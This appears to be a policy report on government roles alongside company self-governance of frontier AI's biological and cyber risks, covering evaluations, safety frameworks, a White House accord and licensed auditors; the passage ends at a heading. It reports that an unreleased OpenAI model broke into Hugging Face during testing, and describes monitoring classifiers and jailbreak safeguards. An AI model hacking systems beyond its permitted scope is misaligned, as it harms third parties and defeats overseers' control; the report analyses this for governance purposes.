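# What governments can add to company self-governance of AI's biological and cyber risks

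## The risks in biology and cyber, and the functions a government could take on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable developed so far. The same model can draft contracts, write software, search a company's network for a way in, and explain to a virologist why an experiment failed. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text and other data rather than building each ability separately, and they find out what it can do by testing it.

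The companies that build frontier models also write most of the rules for testing, securing and releasing them, and for deciding who may use them. This is self-governance, in which companies write, apply and can change their own rules, alone or through an industry body. A company usually sets out its rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or limits on release apply.

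Most frameworks single out biology (often together with chemistry) and cyber. In both fields, a shortage of skilled people has long limited harm, and a model can easily supply that skill to anyone who asks. A single successful attack in either field can also hurt very many people who never dealt with the developer or the user. Fraud and harassment do more damage day to day, but they happen case by case, and authorities can respond as cases appear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, makes a similar distinction. It recommends quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and tests before deployment and thresholds set in advance for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

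Pre-deployment testing examines a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release. Testers most want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model's exam scores are weak evidence of uplift, because a person with a search engine might have done as well, and having all the right answers may not be enough to succeed at the laboratory work.

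### What the models can do in cyber

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. Founded in 2023, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. Its simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

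Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines many in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network whose full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. The attacker begins with access to the network, and AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

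Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI paper behind the test, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that performance grew with the logarithm of the computing used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. A model that fails within a fixed budget might therefore succeed for an attacker who can afford a larger one.

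AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on runs made within weeks, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed AISI's second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* covers a further AISI comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32 steps. In the same comparison, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trailed the closed leaders by about seven months.

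AISI also estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The upward trend seems secure, but its rate is much less certain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, AISI has few human timings for those six, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

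The Last Ones itself raised a larger doubt, because the network had no active defenders or defensive tools and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. Its next published test, Zero Energy, removed part of that doubt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research sides, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research side.

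Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

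These results have substantial caveats. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. No human or AI team was watching the network, one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. That error weakens the evidence on how a model gets into a network more than the evidence on what it does once inside, since the models still had no login credentials and had to find their own path.

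Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, wrote up the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). His reading was more cautious than the title. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the tests do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

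### What the models can do in biology

Written biology tests support the same conclusion as the cyber results. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38%, and frontier models now score far higher. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about why laboratory work goes wrong. The leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. On another benchmark, every AI agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and programming laboratory automation. In three trials, a robot running scripts written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the intended sequence.

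For hands-on laboratory work, the main evidence is a randomised trial with 153 participants, which Chan and colleagues summarise. Novices attempted tasks that stand in for parts of viral reverse genetics, the procedure for producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. Some of them had access to language models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant difference in whether the two groups completed the tasks, which was its primary question, but the novices with a model got modestly further through the intermediate steps.

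This result counts against the strongest claims about mid-2025 models, namely that anyone with a chatbot could do the work. But a trial of this size can miss effects that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups were equal in size and that one novice in ten succeeded without a model. If access to a model doubled that rate to two in ten, a trial of 153 people would still fail to find a significant difference more often than not. For a danger of this kind, that doubling would matter even though most novices would still fail.

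The trial also covered only novices. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. The models it tested are also now dated. In cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, completed every full run. A similar jump is not guaranteed in the laboratory, where dexterity and practice count, but a null result from mid-2025 cannot rule one out. No randomised wet-lab trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

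The newer results come from computer-based studies rather than laboratory experiments. A 2026 study in the same review covered eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity and found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Another analysis disputes the reassuring interpretation of the laboratory evidence, on the grounds that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing. It shows that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercial synthetic DNA. This is a serious finding, but it concerns the accuracy of the guidance, whereas the randomised trial measured novices' success in following guidance.

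SecureBio, a US non-profit, combines several of these benchmarks in a single Bio Capabilities Index. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows the index rising clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. A low score can therefore reflect good safeguards rather than weak ability. This gives testers a reason to want access to models with the safeguards off, which AISI had for Zero Energy.

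Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. They know of no published study in which researchers confirmed in the laboratory that a new, AI-designed human pathogen worked. Researchers have tested AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them were viable. The size of the uplift in physical work is unknown for 2026 models, whereas for cyber there is at least a demonstration under stated conditions.

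### How the two domains differ

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, and a model can find a flaw, write the code that exploits it and carry out the attack. In biology, as SecureBio points out, a person must still acquire materials, get access to equipment and make the protocols work. Several of those steps depend on firms that can refuse, so there are ways to stop a biological attack that don't involve the AI model. The clearest example is the makers of synthetic DNA and RNA, who turn a sequence on a screen into a molecule. Their checks on what customers order and who the customers are are known as synthesis screening.

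Once an attack succeeds, though, recovery is easier in cyber than in biology. A software maker can patch the flaw and victims can restore their systems from backups, but a released pathogen copies itself and nobody can recall it.

In cyber, a patch protects only those who install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. For an energy company, that may mean equipment it needs every day. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, on the NCSC's annual report, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of them, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, rely less on software flaws than on deceived staff or stolen logins, which no patch can fix.

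Cyber defenders also need the capability that makes the models dangerous. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the cloud platform where they do their research. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair exposed systems before others had the model. Withholding such a model from everyone would leave flaws in place for the next attacker. Giving defenders a head start of a few weeks helps them a lot. Biologists also use AI to develop vaccines and treatments, and broad limits would hinder some of that work. But a head start of a few weeks would help much less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer than a patch to make and distribute.

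Judging when a model has become dangerous is also harder in biology than in cyber, where a model either takes over the network or does not. SecureBio expects biological risk to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. The danger also depends on who uses the model. Chan and colleagues distinguish lone actors, who gain information but still lack manpower and equipment, from organised groups that can pool skills, and from insiders who already have a laboratory and can pass identity checks. States already have strong capabilities and may gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

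### Seven functions

A government could take on seven functions to reduce these risks: testing models, setting standards, deciding on access, requiring disclosure and incident reports, compelling or stopping conduct, sharing secret knowledge, and strengthening defences outside the AI companies. Private bodies already do several of these, but they lack the power to compel by law, classified information, and the standing to make agreements with other states. A government therefore adds most to the functions that depend on one of those three.

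Private firms can test models well. The security company Irregular runs models against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class. But private testers depend on the developer for access, and SecureBio notes that companies often define the scope of the tests. A government body without legal powers, such as AISI, also depends on consent, but it can add knowledge from inside the state. The NCSC, for example, helped review the design of Zero Energy, which AISI built with help from the US security company SpecterOps. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to models before release and classified cyber benchmarks, which a private laboratory without security clearance could not run.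 The director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the order. The Commerce Department also has a centre for testing AI models, CAISI, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

Industry bodies and technical institutes could write the standards, as they do in many fields, because the hard part is technical. Two laboratories will report different abilities for the same model if they give it different token budgets, as AISI's results show, so a useful standard has to specify the test set-up as well as the questions. Only a government can make the standard binding, but it can also give developers incentives to be tested. SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological tests for any model it buys or deploys, and that the law protect from liability developers who submit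 to tests and fix the problems found.

Each company currently decides, for the most part, who may use a dangerous capability. Under trusted access, a company gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A private body could do the checking, but it could not see what a government knows about a front company or a foreign laboratory, and it could not stop a customer refused by one developer from going to another. A law that applied the same rule to all developers would close that gap between companies, at least within one country. It would not catch an insider with a real laboratory and a plausible purpose, which is a bigger problem in biology than in cyber.

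Compulsion matters more for disclosure and incident reports. Companies publish test results and accident reports when they choose to, and an industry body can ask its members for more. But a company that would rather stay silent will leave the body or never join, so only law can make it report. Few states have used that power. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

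The function that belongs most clearly to the state is compelling or stopping conduct. An auditor can withhold a certificate, an insurer can refuse cover, and a large customer can stop buying, but none of them can order an unwilling developer to withdraw a model. A government can act before or after release. The strongest form of this power is pre-release approval, a legal rule that no one may release a model until a public authority has reviewed it or a set review period has ended. Governments can also use this power clumsily. According to SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its Fable model. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions.

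Governments and developers need to share secret information with each other. Developers know about unreleased models and unrepaired software flaws. Intelligence agencies know which groups are looking for help and what those groups lack. The agencies' knowledge is probably most valuable in biology, where the threshold is so unclear and where publishing a precise list of missing steps would itself be dangerous. Companies can share information among themselves under contract, but they cannot declassify anything or commit one state to share with another. Cooperation between states has so far gone furthest on methods. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings.

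Private organisations run most of the defences outside the AI companies. Software makers write the patches, hospitals run their own networks and DNA makers screen their own orders. The state can see across all of them and pay for what no single firm would. ITPro reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 cases, and that its Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that someone had probably compromised their systems. In biology the equivalents are disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. These measures help whichever AI model an attacker uses, including one that no government has tested. They are also the only item among the seven that requires nothing of AI developers, which may be why they are the least controversial.

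The table sets out five positions on how to divide the seven functions between government, companies and other private bodies. In the first, companies would keep setting the rules and government would help as a partner. In the second, the checking would go to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that audit AI developers under a government licence or registration. In the third, government would test models itself but could not block their release. The fourth would place legal duties on developers and have a regulator enforce them, and the fifth would require government approval before release. The table simplifies these positions, and actual proposals often mix them.

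| Function | Company self-governance, government as partner | Licensed private auditors | Government testing, no power to block | Legal duties and a regulator | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Companies, with government help by consent | Auditors | Government testers | Companies, under a legal duty | Public authority, or testers it accepts |
| Setting standards | Companies and industry bodies | Government sets aims, auditors set methods | Government testers, as guidance | Law and regulator | Public authority |
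| Deciding on access | Companies | Companies, subject to audit | Companies, with government advice | Companies, within legal limits | Authority can set conditions |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Voluntary | To the auditor | Voluntary, to government | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Compelling or stopping conduct | No new power | Loss of certificate or licence | No new power | Orders and fines | Power to hold back release |
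| Sharing secret knowledge | By agreement | Only with cleared auditors | Built into the tests | With the regulator | Used in the review |
| Defences outside AI companies | Government and industry | Government and industry | Government and industry | Government and industry | Government and industry |

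## The case for company self-governance with government as a partner

Under the first of the five positions, companies set the rules and government helps them. Its supporters first argue that developers are better able to do the work, because a developer has a new model before any outsider sees it, employs the people who trained it, and can change a safeguard the day it finds a fault. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball writes that President Trump told reporters on 29 September 2026 that the models are "very complex" and that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

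### Who holds this view

People who defend company rules disagree about what else government should do. Some want it to keep out of the way, and Trump often talks like one of them. On the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). His administration's conduct is more mixed. In June he had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government access to models before release. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, favours regulation sector by sector, according to MeriTalk. That would leave a health regulator, say, in charge of AI in hospitals, with no regulator for frontier models as such. The declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, also quoted by MeriTalk, stressed "industry-led voluntary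 measures".

Others want the government to do a good deal, as long as it works alongside the companies. Kertai and Castro make this case in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). They wrote it in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They complain that federal agencies have worked on securing AI systems but have done little about attackers who use AI against ordinary software.

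The measures they propose would all be voluntary for developers. Agencies and developers would test models together against realistic attacks and share early intelligence on new AI-enabled techniques. Two federal bodies, the standards institute NIST and the cyber defence agency CISA, would keep security guidance up to date. Congress would fund a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for work that uses frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

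The proposal covers only cyber risks and would not transfer easily to biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. A biological partnership would therefore consist mostly of secret warnings and public spending on defences, and the developer's own model would contribute less.

Some companies support self-governance only as a first stage. Anthropic writes rules for itself, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. The policy accepts that this could take the form of national regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was vaguer, calling the September accord between the White House and the companies "a start."

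### Speed, expertise and foreign rivals

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is a good test of the claim that companies act fast. In July, during testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 18 August OpenAI had introduced new monitoring, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Classifiers, programs trained to sort safe activity from unsafe, read the model's internal activity at every token. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI made it compulsory for all reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

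No legislature could have specified such a measure in a few weeks, or known what it would cost. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, but they can still know too little. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made a broad version of the claim that statutes become outdated quickly. He told reporters that technological advance had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, though he also blamed a lack of consensus. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues more narrowly that rules prescribing each technical safeguard go out of date quickly, while a requirement to have effective controls and submit them to independent tests may last much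 longer.

The narrow version of the argument is more convincing, but it concerns how to write a statute. A legal duty to test for biological uplift would still apply after better tests were developed. The argument supports leaving the choice of methods to people who can revise them quickly, but it gives little reason to let companies decide whether to test.

Supporters also fear that heavy rules would let China take the lead. Trump describes a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". How much a rule would reduce the lead depends on what it delays. Suppose foreign rivals are about seven months behind, the gap AISI found between open-weight models and the closed leaders in cyber. A fixed one-month review would then take one month off the lead in released models, and the loss would not grow with each generation if the developer kept working during the review. The effects of a rule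 that slowed research or training would build up over time. The argument from rivalry is therefore strong against rules that slow development but fairly weak against short, fixed reviews.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its own promises. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it says this has not happened yet. Competition makes it hard for a company to bind itself alone, which is a problem for self-governance because it relies on such commitments. A law covering every developer in a country would remove the competitive pressure between domestic companies but not the pressure from foreign ones, so its effect would depend largely on which rivals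 a company fears.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks follow much the same sequence, beginning with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause harm and how. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The second covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

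The company then states how much help from a model would be too much. Anthropic labels its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic training make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to get from design to dissemination.

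"Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline matters because if Anthropic compared each model with the one before it, many small steps could take the company past the threshold without any single step looking serious.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and applies them to both cyber and biology. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. In biology,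 High covers help for novices with known threats and Critical includes help for experts with new ones, so the two levels roughly match CB-1 and CB-2.

Next, the company must decide whether a model has crossed the line. In biology nobody can ethically run the real test, so the company must infer the answer from written questions, computer-based tasks and harmless laboratory work. Anthropic says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will settle the matter. It therefore asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and concedes that one actor's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company exercises much of its discretion at this step, where two honest teams could disagree about the same results.

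When a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, which cover both misuse of the model and theft of its parameters. Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for the protections against misuse. Classifiers screen each question, and each answer as the model produces it, so they can intervene immediately. A slower system checks conversations afterwards, using a cheap model to scan everything and a stronger one to examine whatever looks suspicious. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers. Vetted users can get exemptions.

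Anthropic lists its own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, and at CB-2 the two differ. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or do catastrophic harm with stolen parameters. That would probably require security at about level four of the five defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan at CB-2 is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share what it learns with policymakers. Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry-wide standard for CB-1, but it does not say this for CB-2.

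The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic publishes redacted Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company disputes an earlier Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

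Anthropic has an unusual additional check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust authority to request outside review of Risk Reports, power to approve the reviewers, and a right to regular briefings. None of these powers lets the Trust stop a release, though it has some indirect influence through the directors it chooses. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, and rules forbid retaliation against them. These checks could well restrain a hasty executive, but everyone who can overrule that executive is either inside the company or on a body the company created.

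### What companies share with each other and with outsiders

Each company's framework applies only to that company, but attackers can try several companies. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body that addresses this gap. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under a March 2025 agreement, members share information about vulnerabilities in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

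Sharing of this kind is valuable because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The companies can also do it without waiting for a government to set up a channel. However, they have to leave out the most dangerous details when they share information about biology, and the Forum has no authority over developers that don't join.

Outside evaluators offer a different check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Outside testers normally get a nearly finished model for a limited time before its release, whereas embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could follow a model through training and internal use. The Hugging Face breach supports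 the change, because the model responsible was unreleased and a test just before launch would have come too late. The value of the pledges will depend on terms such as which systems the evaluators can see and what they may publish.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

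Kumari's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four commitments. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team is to check that these controls work and that any faults are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board is to receive reports from both the team and the auditor and oversee the repairs.

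The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. National Law Review points out that it also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to, so the accord may have the largest effect on signatories that had previously done the least.

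*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the accord appears to move in the opposite direction from the June executive order. The two are compatible in principle, since a company can submit a model to government testers and also hire an auditor. But the emphasis has clearly changed, because under the accord a private firm hired by the company does the outside checking.

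The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the government's part in the follow-up. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

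The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But by the White House's account, their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and they named no penalty for a company that reports late.

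On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, which the accord had lacked. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance, a looser promise than the others.

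The order of these dates is a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would presumably apply. That could work well if the auditor helps draft demanding standards, or badly if the company writes them to fit what it already does. The dates still improve on the September text, because outsiders can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, although they will find it much harder to check whether the audit is any good.

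A partnership between the White House and a few large companies also raises a fairness problem. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the treatment of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A small company cannot follow rules it has not seen, and the public cannot tell whether those rules are strict. Some secrecy is still reasonable where a document describes how to attack something.

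### Access that the company can withdraw

Under self-governance, a company decides whether to admit outside evaluators and auditors. It can give them less time, an older version of the model or a narrower set of questions, and it can end the arrangement. It has the most reason to restrict or end their access when they find something that would delay a valuable release. SecureBio observes that companies often define the scope of outside tests, which suggests that the milder restrictions are already common.

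A supporter of the position can reply that outsiders often learn more when a company consents than they would if it were compelled. AISI has no regulatory powers, yet it tested OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards switched off. A company that expected to be fined for each finding might route every request through its lawyers and hand over only what the law required. Companies also have reasons not to withdraw. They made their commitments in public, beside a president whose task force is watching, and the accord notes that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. A signatory that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would give Congress a good reason to codify them.

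Companies can also make it harder for themselves to withdraw from outside review. Anthropic has done a little of this by letting its Trust approve the reviewers. A company could go further by signing fixed-term contracts with evaluators, publishing what they may see, and guaranteeing their right to announce that the company has cut their access.

The reply is fairly persuasive about companies openly dismissing an evaluator, but much less so about companies quietly restricting an evaluator's access. Few people would notice if a company gave an evaluator two weeks with a model instead of four, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the difference. In cyber, security teams may discover what a restricted review missed, because they use the strongest models on real systems. Far fewer people could notice a missed biological capability, and those who did would have good reasons not to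 publish the details.

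## The case for private auditors licensed by government

Under self-governance, a company can quietly give an evaluator two weeks with a model instead of four. Supporters of licensed auditors want to take away that choice. A government would decide who is fit to audit AI developers, the law would set what auditors may see, and stricter versions would require every large developer to hire a licensed auditor. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two new laws on auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

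### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on accidents. Private regulators, some for profit and some not, develop ways to achieve those outcomes, obtain a licence and sell their services to companies that build or use AI. Each directly regulates its own customers, and the government licenses several in each field so that they compete.

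Supporters expect private auditors to hire faster than a government agency and to replace poor tests without waiting for a legislature to act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), which helped draft the main federal proposal, calls private auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the licence is meant to hold all private regulators to the same standard of public protection, so that they compete only on cost and convenience. This works if the government can measure how well the public is protected. A government that licensed private regulators for delivery vans could count the crashes and drop any regulator whose customers had too many. It could not do the same for pandemics started with help from an AI model, because even ten years without one would be little evidence of which auditors were good. Since nobody could judge the auditors' quality,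 developers would see only their prices and how much trouble they cause, and the easiest way for an auditor to win customers would be to ask less of them. The approach suits cyber risks better because break-ins are common enough to count, though it is often hard to show which AI model, if any, an attacker used.

Hadfield and Clark accept in their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that the model will not work in all circumstances, but they still want governments to add it to their options quickly. The American schemes that followed are narrower than the original model, with auditors who inspect and report but don't regulate.

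### From licence to loss of licence

The government first has to identify competent auditors, which is hard when few people outside the AI companies have tested a frontier model. Many of those few once worked for a developer or might like to. California's law on auditor registration, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. It also bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are auditing it, but apparently sets no waiting period afterwards.

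An audit depends on access and money. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as those involved in the break-in. An investigator in that position depends on the company's generosity and on a tool that might share the faults of the model under investigation. A licensing law could address the first problem by requiring developers to provide computing power.

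An auditor's finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. AB 1405 usefully requires the auditor to list any material gaps in the systems, information or access that the company provided, which outsiders would otherwise miss. But the auditor delivers the report to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it or fix anything. Any remedy has to come from someone else, whether a regulator, a court or a large customer.

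Finally, the government must be willing to revoke licences. According to CalMatters, the California agency may remove an auditor from the register for a violation, after written notice and a chance to correct it. The threat is credible only while other auditors can take over the work. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms were left to audit most large American public companies, and regulators have worried ever since about losing another. The market for frontier AI audits could be even thinner, with perhaps half a dozen large customers, and an auditor that lost one of them might lose much of its income.

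### What the laws require

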